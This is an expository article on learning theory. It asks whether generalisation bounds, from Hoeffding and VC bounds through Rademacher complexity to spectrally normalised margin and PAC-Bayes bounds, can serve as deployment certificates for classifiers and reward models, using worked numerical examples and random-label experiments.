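# Whether generalisation bounds can certify learned classifiers and reward models

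## What a generalisation bound promises and what a certificate needs

A generalisation bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, trace the modern theory to Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" framework of 1984 and to work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the 1960s. Researchers mostly use such bounds to compare learning methods or to explain why some of them succeed. A more practical but more demanding use would be to treat the bound as a certificate, a number that someone could rely on before putting a particular model into service.

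A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "no cat" to a photograph. A reward model assigns a score to a response, typically a text written by a language model. Developers usually fit the reward model to human choices between pairs of responses, most often using the Bradley–Terry model of how scores produce choices. They then use the scores to train another model (the policy) or to select among its outputs. Because a reward model in effect picks the better of two responses, it is a classifier with two labels, and theory built for classifiers can be applied to it.

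### True error, training error and the sample

The *true error* of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution that the data come from. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, true error is the probability of a mistake on a fresh input. It cannot be observed because the distribution is unknown. The *training error* is the average loss on the sample used to fit the model, and it can be calculated from that sample. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives a weather example in which a rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 recorded days, while its true error might be 50 per cent. The *generalisation gap* is true error minus training error, which would be 12 percentage points in this example.

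Connecting training error to true error requires an assumption about how the sample was drawn. The standard assumption is that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution, separately from the others. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption behind his results, and concedes that even well-separated days of weather satisfy it only approximately. If independence fails so badly that 10,000 examples are all copies of a single one, the training error is either 0 or 100 per cent whatever the true error is, and the sample carries no more evidence than one example.

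Even an independent sample may not represent the distribution it was drawn from. Sterkenburg (2023) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that a learning method can only do well on representative samples, and that there is always some small probability of drawing an unrepresentative one. Any guarantee is therefore probabilistic. The *confidence parameter* δ is the probability of such a failure that the user will tolerate.

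### One model, fixed in advance

Take a single classifier, chosen before anyone looks at the sample, and let n be the number of examples. Its mistakes behave like n flips of a biased coin whose bias is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of mistakes can fall below that bias:

P(true error − training error ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves it by multiplying the total deviation by a positive number λ and exponentiating, which leaves the event unchanged but makes large deviations count for far more. Markov's inequality then bounds the event's probability, since a non-negative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Because the examples are independent, the mean of the exponentiated sum splits into a product of n means, each of which is at most e^(λ²/8)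 by Hoeffding's lemma. The resulting bound is e^(nλ²/8 − nλε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals the right-hand side above. Without independence, the mean may not split into a product, and the proof fails.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many examples. With the same 10,000 examples, lowering δ to one in a million raises the term only to 2.6 points.

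### Why the guarantee fails for a model chosen from the data

Learning means choosing a model because it did well on the sample, and the argument above does not hold for a model chosen that way. Suppose 1,000 rules label inputs by independent coin flips, so that each has a true error of 50 per cent, and each is tested on 100 labelled examples. The best rule will typically make about 34 mistakes. For 100 examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's term is 12 points, so the formula would wrongly put that rule's true error at no more than 46 per cent. The chance that the bound fails like this for any one rule is about 0.6 per cent, well below the permitted 5 per cent. But the chance that it fails for at least one of the 1,000 rules is above 99 per cent, and whenever that happens, the rule with the fewest mistakes is one of those for which it fails.

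Seldin gives a more extreme case, in which a learner has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, the sample consists of n random draws from them, and the *hypothesis class*, the set of all functions the learner could return, contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the numbers. Some function in the class therefore fits the sample perfectly, but only by memorising the answers. It can do no better than chance on the students missing from the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its true error is at least 25 per cent.

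Sterkenburg explains that a learner needs a guarantee that covers every function in the class at once. If all the training errors on a sample are close to the corresponding true errors, then the training error of whichever function the learner picks is a good estimate of its true error.

### The union bound and its weighted form

For a class of M functions the *union bound* provides this. The probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each function may violate its limit with probability δ/M, then the probability of any violation at all is at most δ. Putting δ/M in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M functions at once,

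true error ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a single rule fixed in advance. If the chosen rule errs on 4 per cent of the sample, its true error is at most 6.2 per cent. A million candidates would raise the term only to 2.9 points, because the term depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the coin-flipping case the corrected term is 22 points, so the upper limit on the lucky rule's error is 56 per cent, which is above its true error.

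M has to count every rule that the data could have led someone to choose. If a team tries 1,000 rules, rejects them all and tries another 1,000 on the same sample, M is at least 2,000. It is larger if the first results influenced which rules went into the second batch.

A learner that makes no mistakes on the sample gets a much better rate. A rule with true error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn), and summing over the class limits the true error to (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n. In the running example that is 0.1 per cent. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) connects this version to Hume's problem of induction. It describes a class of situations in which induction works with high probability, provided the examples are independent and the hypotheses are few enough to have short descriptions.

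Nothing requires the M functions to share δ equally. Give each function h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and let h violate its limit with probability P(h)δ. The failure probabilities still add up to at most δ, and the gap for h is now at most

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Seldin describes δ as a confidence budget that can be divided unevenly among the rules. If one of the 1,000 rules gets half the budget and the other 999 split the rest equally, the bound adds 1.4 points for the favoured rule instead of 2.2, and 2.3 points for each of the others. The class of rules can also be infinite, provided it is countable. Seldin applies the bound to binary decision trees of unlimited depth, giving deeper trees smaller shares of δ. On 10,000 examples at δ = 0.05, his formula adds 2.4 points for a tree of depth 3 and 19 points for a tree of depth 10.

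The weights must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a failure probability chosen independently of the sample. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that any prior weighting gives a valid bound, even one the training procedure never used, and that a poor weighting only makes the bound loose. The weighting also works with bounds other than Hoeffding's. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) notes that assigning each hypothesis a failure probability of P(h)δ converts any test-set bound into a training-set bound, so the exact binomial limits used for held-out data can be applied to training data too. The requirement that the hypotheses be countable is more restrictive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, judges the plain finite-class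 count too crude for neural networks with real-valued parameters, though it keeps the principle that a shorter description of the learned model gives a tighter guarantee.

### What the probability refers to

The 95 per cent probability in the running example is over the draw of the sample. Seldin points out that the training error is random because it varies with the sample, while a given model's true error is fixed but unknown. Once the sample is drawn and the model chosen, its true error is either below 6.2 per cent or not. Saying that this model has a 95 per cent chance of an error below 6.2 per cent would require a prior distribution over true errors, which the bound does not include.

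The 95 per cent figure describes the whole procedure. If many teams each drew their own sample, fitted a model and computed the limit, at most one in twenty would be expected to get a false limit. A team with an unrepresentative sample would usually have no way of finding out. Seldin compares such a team to someone who flips a fair coin 1,000 times, sees only heads, and has no other evidence about the coin.

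The probability also does not apply to the next input specifically. True error is an average, so a classifier can satisfy a limit of 6.2 per cent and still get every input of some particular kind wrong, as long as that kind makes up no more than 6.2 per cent of the inputs it receives.

A bound can hold and still be *vacuous*, which means it is no better than what anyone knows without looking at the model. Valle-Pérez and Louis apply the word to error limits above 100 per cent, which every model satisfies. A limit can also reasonably be called vacuous if random guessing would do as well, which means 50 per cent for two equally common labels and 90 per cent for ten. For the student ID numbers, the finite-class formula gives a limit of at least 83 per cent, which is consistent with a true error of 25 per cent or more but useless. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on its inputs. The margin for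 1,000 rules is 2.2 points with 10,000 examples and 70 points with ten.

### Five conditions for a certificate

Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven desiderata for theories that predict how well deep networks generalise. Four of them ask the predicted error to follow the actual error as the data, the sample size, the architecture or the optimiser changes. A certificate can do without those, since a bound that ranks architectures wrongly may still hold for the one model somebody wants to deploy. Their other three are that the bound be non-vacuous, efficiently computable and rigorous, with assumptions that hold where people apply it. These carry over, but deployment adds requirements of its own. A generalisation bound serves as a certificate if it meets five conditions:

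1. Someone can compute the right-hand side.
2. The result is below the level that the decision requires.
3. It concerns the very model that goes into service.
4. Deployment draws its inputs from the distribution that produced the sample.
5. The loss in the bound is the harm that matters.

The weighted bound meets the computability requirement, because the team counts the mistakes and the examples and chooses P and δ itself. Other bounds contain quantities that nobody can calculate. One that Wilson discusses increases with the length of the shortest program that generates the model, which is uncomputable in general. He instead uses the size of a compressed file, with a small correction, which can be computed and can only loosen the bound.

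How low a certified error bound must be depends on the use, and the requirement can be far stricter than "non-vacuous". With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the Hoeffding form cannot certify a true error below 2.2 per cent, even for a rule that makes no errors on those examples. Reducing the gap between observed and true error to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.5 million examples for a single fixed model and about 5 million for the 1,000 rules.

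The union bound covers any model in the class, however the team selects it, but no model outside the class. Further training on new data, or rounding the weights to save memory, produces a different function with its own true error. The old limit applies to that function only if it was also in the class and someone has measured its training error. PAC-Bayes bounds raise a related difficulty because, in their basic form, they apply to a classifier that draws a new model at random for each prediction.

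The theorem assumes that the sample matches the data seen in deployment, and no term in the bound grows when that assumption fails. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. The model's accuracy can change dramatically, even though both sources are in English. The bound would stay the same, because every number in it comes from the original sample.

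An otherwise sound certificate can fail if it bounds the wrong loss. In another of Seldin's examples, a fire alarm that misses a fire costs its owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a false alarm costs 2,000. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a fire. An alarm that never rings then has a true error of 0.01 per cent and costs 300 kroner per input on average. One that catches every fire but rings falsely on 1 per cent of inputs errs a hundred times as often but costs about 20 kroner. A bound on the error rate would favour the useless alarm. One can bound the cost directly, but Hoeffding's term grows in proportion to the range of the loss. For one fixed alarm, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term is about 36,700 kroner per input, whereas calling the fire brigade every time would cost no more than 2,000. The bound on cost is therefore vacuous, even though the bound on the error rate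 looks excellent. For a reward model, the usual loss is disagreement with a person's choice between two responses, but the harm from a wrong ranking depends on how the policy uses the scores.

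## Bounds from the size of the model class

The union bound depends on the number of candidate functions, M, and most model classes are too large to count. For example, rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold have real-valued weights, so there are uncountably many of them and ln M is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the different ways the functions can label a finite set of inputs. There are only finitely many such labellings, and functions that label the set identically make the same mistakes on it.

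### Growth function and VC dimension

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of judging from colour and softness whether a mango is good. With both features on a scale from 0 to 1, each mango is a point in a square, and a linear rule is a line across the square that labels the mangoes on one side good. Moving the line changes a label only when the line crosses a point. For ten mangoes, no three of which lie on a straight line, linear rules can produce only 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

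The *growth function* Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on any m inputs. If the class produces all 2^m labellings of some set of m inputs, it *shatters* that set. The *VC dimension* d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Lines in the plane shatter the corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any corner from the other two. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line isolates it. Lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3, and linear rules with k features and a threshold have VC dimension k + 1.

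Beyond m = d, the growth function stops doubling with each new input. Sauer's lemma limits it to (em/d)^d, so its logarithm grows only in proportion to d ln m. If d is infinite, as it is for the class of polynomial rules of every degree, the number of labellings keeps doubling and no sample size is enough. Training errors converge to true errors across the whole class, whatever the distribution, exactly when d is finite. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this equivalence the fundamental result of the theory.

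### Replacing the distribution with a second sample

Counting labellings on the sample is not enough, because functions that agree on the sample may differ on other inputs and so have different true errors. *Symmetrisation* therefore replaces the true error with the error on a second, imagined sample of n examples from the same distribution. Suppose that some function's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε. If nε² is at least 2, then with probability at least one half that function's error on the imagined sample is no more than ε/2 below its true error, and so exceeds its training error by more than ε/2. The probability that some function has a gap above ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some function's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

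The new event involves only 2n inputs, on which the class can produce at most Π(2n) labellings. Pair each real example with an imagined one and flip a coin to decide whether the two change places. Because all the examples are i.i.d., swapping them leaves every probability unchanged. For any one labelling, a difference above ε/2 now requires the coins to put far more of the mistakes on one side, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that to e^(−nε²/8). The union bound over labellings then gives

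P(some function has a gap above ε) ≤ 2 Π(2n) e^(−nε²/8)

or, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every function in the class,

generalisation gap ≤ √( 8 (ln Π(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n )

The growth function has taken the place of M. A sharper version due to Vapnik replaces the factor 8 with 1, at the cost of changing ln(2/δ) to ln(4/δ) and adding 1/n at the end. Substituting Sauer's limit and dropping the small constants produces the form that people usually quote, an aviation regulator among them:

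generalisation gap ≤ √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

This short form is meant for samples many times larger than d. For the mango rule with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it gives 5.4 percentage points, and restoring Vapnik's constants raises this to 5.8. A certificate should use the larger figure because the theorem does not prove the smaller one.

Valle-Pérez and Louis note that the VC bound is optimal, up to a constant factor, among bounds on the gap that depend only on the class and hold for every distribution. A better proof would therefore not shrink these numbers much, and getting a much smaller figure requires putting more information into the bound.

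### The VC dimension of neural networks

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, settled the question almost completely for ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. Among networks with W parameters and L layers, the largest VC dimension lies between

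c · W L log(W/L) and C · W L log W

where c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. The dimension can thus exceed the number of parameters many times over. The proof of the lower limit shows how. Arrange the inputs in a grid and choose any labelling of it. For each row, the network stores a single weight, a binary fraction whose digits are the labels along that row. Its first layer selects the weight for the row, and the remaining layers extract the digit for the column. One weight can therefore hold many labels, and a deeper network can read out more of them.

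The construction yields one such network for each size, so a particular architecture may have a lower dimension. A certificate needs the upper limit, which holds for every architecture of a given size. Bartlett and colleagues also give that limit with explicit constants. A small image classifier with 2,352 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and a single output has about 1.2 million parameters, and their formula puts the upper limit on its dimension at about 38 million.

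A smaller d of 25 million is roughly the number of weights in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. To bring the gap down to 0.1, the short form requires d ln(2n/d)/n to be 0.01, so n must be about 728 times d, or about 18 billion labelled examples. With Vapnik's constants it is 21 billion, and with those of the simpler proof about 215 billion. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has about 1.28 million training images. The choice of δ hardly matters, since ln(1/δ) is about 3 at δ = 0.05, while d ln(2n/d) is about 182 million. As in the finite case, a faster rate applies if the network makes no training errors, but the usual bound of that kind still needs about 5 billion examples to certify a true error of 10 per cent.

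### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension describes the worst set of inputs that anyone could choose, and the inputs in a real sample may be much easier to handle. *Rademacher complexity* measures the class on the sample itself, by how well its functions can fit random signs. Give each of the n inputs a sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, by flipping a coin. Then find the function in the class whose outputs, also +1 or −1, agree best with those signs, and average the agreement over all possible coin flips:

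R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A function that matches a share a of the signs scores 2a − 1. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function matches half the signs on average. A class that can match every set of signs has complexity 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in the class,

true error ≤ training error + R + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

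Suppose that 10,000 examples contain only 100 distinct inputs, each appearing 100 times, and that the class consists of all possible functions. If the inputs could have been anything, the class has infinite VC dimension. But a function must give all 100 copies of an input the same output, so it can at best match the majority of their random signs. R is therefore about 0.08, and the bound adds 12 percentage points to the training error.

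For large networks, measuring the class on real inputs turns out not to help.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks on the relabelled images. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images in ten classes. The table gives percentage accuracies for runs without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

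| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 10.12 | 82.00 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
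| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

Every network memorised essentially all the random labels and did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. It fitted 91.18 per cent when trained with weight decay and dropout, two common safeguards against overfitting.

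These accuracies can be converted almost directly into Rademacher complexity. The ten classes are split into two groups of five, one for each sign. To fit a set of random signs, each image is given a random class from the group for its sign. These labels are uniformly random over the ten classes, like those in the experiment, so a network that fits 99.34 per cent of them matches at least that share of the signs. Its score is at least 2 × 0.9934 − 1, or about 0.99. With 50,000 images, the best score hardly varies between sets of random signs, so a single training run is good evidence about the average. With R near 1, the upper limit on the true error is about 100 per cent or higher, whatever the training error.

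A high score proves that the complexity is high, but a low score may only mean that the optimiser failed to find the best function in the class. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet with weight decay did not converge on random labels, but that alone would not certify that the class has low complexity.

They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with k features. The first layer projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and places one unit's threshold just before each point. Each unit affects only the points beyond its threshold, so one can set the output weights from left to right, fitting each point without changing the output at earlier ones. About 102,000 weights would be enough for the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 values each, and the smallest network in the table has nearly twelve times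 as many.

### The random-label check

The experiment also provides a way of checking other bounds. Suppose someone claims that

true error ≤ training error + B

where B may depend on the architecture, the sample size, δ and even the images, but not on the labels or on the weights that training produced. If the theorem holds for every distribution, it holds for one that pairs the CIFAR-10 images with random labels. On a sample from that distribution, the small Inception network reaches zero training error, while its true error is 90 per cent. B must therefore be at least 90 percentage points. Restoring the true labels does not change B, so the limit for the useful network is also at least 90 per cent, although that network gets only about 14 per cent of test images wrong. If B were smaller, the bound would be false for the memorising network. A bound that depends on the model only through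 its training error therefore cannot be both small and true for a network that can memorise random labels.

The confidence parameter doesn't avoid this problem, because memorisation succeeds on practically every random labelling, not just 5 per cent of them. Assuming that labels are free of noise doesn't help either. If every possible image had a fixed random label, the labels would be deterministic, but the training images would still provide no information about the labels of the others.

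Anyone can check a bound for a large network by retraining the network on random labels and recalculating the bound. If the result is clearly below the error of random guessing, either the theorem does not cover this case or someone has made a mistake. A valid bound that gives a useful figure on the true labels must therefore contain some quantity that differs between the two trained networks. Margins and weight norms are candidates, since they measure size more finely than a count of labellings does. A bound that passes the check may still be invalid, or vacuous on the true labels.

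Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to *uniform stability*, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one training example changes. It depends only on the algorithm, so it has the same value for true and random labels.

Training on real images may never reach the memorising functions, which would then be irrelevant. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains that a bound has to cover only a smaller class of functions if the algorithm returns a function from that class on nearly every sample from the actual distribution. But the same algorithm does reach the memorising functions when the labels are random, so the smaller class depends on the data distribution as well as on the algorithm. For a certificate, someone would have to justify the restriction to that class in advance, and a few training runs in which the weights stayed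 small do not prove it. Nagarajan also shows that in some settings the bound is vacuous even with the tightest such restriction.

### What these bounds still certify

The theory gives usable bounds for small model classes. A linear rule with ten features has VC dimension 11. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and Vapnik's constants, its true error exceeds its training error by at most 9.9 percentage points. A million examples reduce that to 1.2 points.

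As with a finite class, the count must account for any selection made with the labels. If a team uses the same 10,000 examples to pick the ten features from 1,000, the class contains a set of linear rules for every choice of ten. This adds about 54 to the logarithm of the growth function and raises the margin from 9.9 to 12.3 points. The team can also leave the number of features open by splitting δ among the possible numbers, which raises the margin only slightly. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the resulting method, *structural risk minimisation*, which selects the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class.

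The growth function of small decision trees can be bounded by direct counting. Suppose a tree of depth 3 has seven yes-or-no splits, each comparing one of 20 numerical features with a threshold. A threshold on one feature can divide the 20,000 inputs in the symmetrisation argument in at most 20,001 ways, so each split has at most 400,020 distinguishable settings. The eight leaves can be labelled in 2^8 ways. The growth function is therefore at most 400,020^7 × 2^8, and its logarithm is at most 96. This gives a margin of 10 percentage points. The earlier margin of 2.4 points was for trees of the same depth with fixed splits, where only the leaf labels were learned.

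Such a certificate can cover a classifier that uses a large network if the network is fixed in advance. Suppose a network trained on other data turns each input into 4,096 numbers, and a team fits only a linear rule to those numbers. The relevant VC dimension is 4,097, however many weights the network has, and bounding the gap at 0.1 requires about 3.5 million examples. If the team then adjusts the network's weights on the same examples, the class grows to include every function those adjustments could have produced, and the VC dimension of 4,097 no longer applies.

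## Margin and norm-based bounds

The random-label check does not rule out bounds that use the *margin*, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label. A classifier that is right by a wide margin would still be right if its weights changed slightly. A coarse description of the weights can therefore reproduce its answers, and there are far fewer coarse descriptions than exact ones.

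### Linear classifiers and the ramp loss

A linear rule for two labels, +1 and −1, predicts the sign of the score w·x, a weighted sum of the features. Its margin on an example (x, y) is y(w·x), which is positive when the rule is right. The *ramp loss* at margin γ is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least γ, and 1 − margin/γ in between. This loss is always at least the ordinary loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so an upper bound on its average over the distribution is also an upper bound on the true error. Its average on the sample is at most the share of examples with margin below γ.

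Suppose that no input is longer than r and that the weight vector is no longer than Λ. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where the complexity is an average over samples as well as over random signs. Three steps turn this into a formula:

1. The ramp loss changes by at most 1/γ per unit of margin. By a standard result, Talagrand's contraction lemma, the complexity of the losses is therefore at most 1/γ times that of the scores.
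2. For any given signs σᵢ, the weight vector that agrees best with them points along the sum Σ σᵢxᵢ and has the full length Λ. The complexity of the scores is thus Λ/n times the average length of that sum.
3. The sum is a random walk of n steps, none longer than r. Because the signs are independent, its average squared length is at most nr², and so its average length is at most r√n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, for every such rule,

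true error ≤ training ramp loss + 2rΛ/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The bound does not depend on the number of features, because a random walk with steps of a fixed length gets no farther from its start in more dimensions. With inputs and weights of length 1, γ = 0.1, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 0.063 and 0.004, a total of 6.7 percentage points.

This bound passes the random-label check. Every rule has a true error rate of 50 per cent on coin-flip labels. A rule that fitted all 100,000 examples with margin γ would have no ramp loss, so on at least 95 per cent of samples the bound's added terms would have to reach 50 percentage points, which requires γ to be no more than about 0.013. A linear rule with enough features can still memorise random labels, but only with narrow margins. For example, if the 100,000 inputs are all perpendicular to one another, the widest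 margin it can achieve on all of them is 1/√n, or about 0.003.

### Choosing the margin after training

A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but makes more training examples count as failures. Suppose 3 per cent of the training margins are below 0.05, 5 per cent are below 0.1 and 12 per cent are below 0.2. With the numbers above, the limit on the true error is 16.0 per cent at γ = 0.05, 11.7 per cent at 0.1 and 15.5 per cent at 0.2. The theorem covers only a γ fixed in advance, so it does not let the team compute all three limits and report the lowest.

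The union bound solves this with only a small increase in the limit. The team lists 100 values of γ in advance, from 0.01 to 1.00, and gives each a failure probability of δ/100. The limit at γ = 0.1 then rises from 11.7 to 11.9 per cent, and the team may pick whichever listed value turns out best. The team does not need a list for the length of the weight vector, because dividing the weights by their length changes no prediction. It can also scale every input to length 1 before training, which sets r to 1.

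### Normalising the margin of a network

In a network, scale is harder to control. Multiplying the last layer of a ReLU network by 10 makes every score and margin ten times as large without changing the predictions. If the complexity term did not grow with the weights, scaling up the last layer could make the bound arbitrarily small.

One way to remove this free guarantee is to divide the margin by a limit on how much the network can amplify a change in its input. The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how far the output can move per unit of movement in the input. Such a limit is called a *Lipschitz constant*. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing another by 10 changes neither this product nor the network's function.

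### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this idea into a theorem. (Bartlett had also worked on the VC-dimension limits for ReLU networks.) With probability at least 1 − δ, for every margin γ and every setting of the weights,

true error ≤ share of training margins at or below γ + Õ( rC ln h / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

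C = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The first term on the right replaces the training error. In the second, r is again a limit on the length of the inputs, and h is the largest number of inputs or units in any layer. The complexity C has two factors. One is the product of the spectral norms sᵢ of the L layers. The other adds up a contribution from each layer that depends on bᵢ, the distance between the layer's weights and a reference matrix chosen in advance. This distance is the sum, over the layer's units, of the length of the difference between the unit's incoming weight vector and the matching vector in the reference. The reference can be zero, or the identity for networks whose layers make small corrections to their input. It can also be the random initial weights, because they do not depend on the data.

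The symbol Õ omits constants and some logarithmic factors, so computing a limit from this form requires restoring them from the proof. For each layer, the proof constructs a finite list of matrices such that every permitted weight matrix acts on the sample almost exactly like one on the list. An approximation error in one layer can grow by a factor of the spectral norm in each later layer, which is why the bound contains the product of the spectral norms. The number of networks that can be built from the lists is the product of the lists' lengths, so its logarithm is a sum over layers. This logarithm plays much the same role as ln M did for a finite class.

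To estimate the size of C, suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 units, each layer has spectral norm 2, and each unit's incoming weights have length 1. The reference is zero, and both r and γ are 10. The product of the norms is 1,024, the other factor is about 15,800, and C is about 16 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ examples to reduce the complexity term to 0.1. If every spectral norm were 1, the product would be 1, but the other factor alone would still require about 100 billion examples. Using the initial weights as the reference helps if training changed them little. With spectral norms of 2, if each unit's weight vector moved by only 0.1, C would be a tenth as large and the number of examples a hundredth, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴.

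Better proofs can reduce these numbers only by a limited amount. Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks whose norm product is below a given level grows at least in proportion to that level. A bound that uses this complexity and describes a network only by its norm product must therefore include the whole product. Their lower bound does not include the second factor, so a sharper proof might still reduce that factor.

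### Margins on true and random labels

The same researchers trained an AlexNet without regularisation on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using both true and random labels. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked much the same for true and random labels. After being divided by C and the scale of the inputs, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones. True MNIST labels gave far larger normalised margins than true CIFAR-10 labels, in line with the usual error of about 1 per cent on MNIST. Random MNIST labels gave slightly smaller margins than random CIFAR-10 labels.

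They also tracked these quantities during training. The product of the norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, so anyone relying on the product alone would wrongly conclude that the network was getting worse. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins. The researchers also added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images. The noise changed the predicted label for 5.86 per cent of the 100 images with the lowest margins but only 0.04 per cent of those with high margins, which supports reading the margin as room for error.

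The normalised margin therefore differs between a network that has learned and one that has memorised. But the researchers plotted distributions of margins instead of computing a bound on the error, and their normalisation left out the logarithmic terms. One of their comparisons also suggests that the bound would be poor. Normalised margins for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 finer classes, were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. A valid bound on the error is at least 90 per cent for the random labels, so a bound that depends on the network almost entirely through these margins must be about 90 per cent or more for CIFAR-100 too.

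Bartlett and colleagues point out that nobody had proved that ordinary training leads to large margins. This is a serious gap if the goal is to explain why networks generalise, but it matters less for a certificate, since a team can measure its own network's margins after training.

### The same bound from noisy weights

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) reached a similar result by analysing how much random noise a network's weights can tolerate. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of the noisy networks. The bound's complexity term is the divergence between two distributions over weights, one fixed in advance and one centred on the trained weights. More noise makes the two distributions overlap more, which reduces this term.

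To get from the noisy networks back to the trained one, the proof requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise move no score by as much as γ/4 on any possible input. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it moves by less than γ/2. If the trained network makes a mistake, the noisy network's margin there is below γ/2, and wherever the noisy margin is below γ/2, the trained network's margin is below γ. The true error of the trained network is therefore at most its share of training margins at or below γ, plus

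4 √( (divergence + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

The next step is to find how much noise is safe. If the noise in each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1/L times that of the layer itself, the output moves by at most

e · r · (s₁ × … × s_L) × Σ uᵢ/sᵢ

where uᵢ is the spectral norm of the noise in layer i. After rebalancing the layers so that each has the same spectral norm β, the proof sets the standard deviation of the noise to

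σ = γ / ( 42 L r β^(L−1) √( h ln(4hL) ) )

The divergence is then at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². Because σ depends on the norm of the trained weights, which nobody knows in advance, the proof covers a grid of possible values with a union bound. Written in terms of norms, and without constants, the added term is

√( ( r²L²h ln(Lh) Φ + ln(Ln/δ) ) / (γ²n) ), where Φ = (s₁ × … × s_L)² × Σ Fᵢ²/sᵢ²

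Here Fᵢ is the *Frobenius norm* of layer i, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

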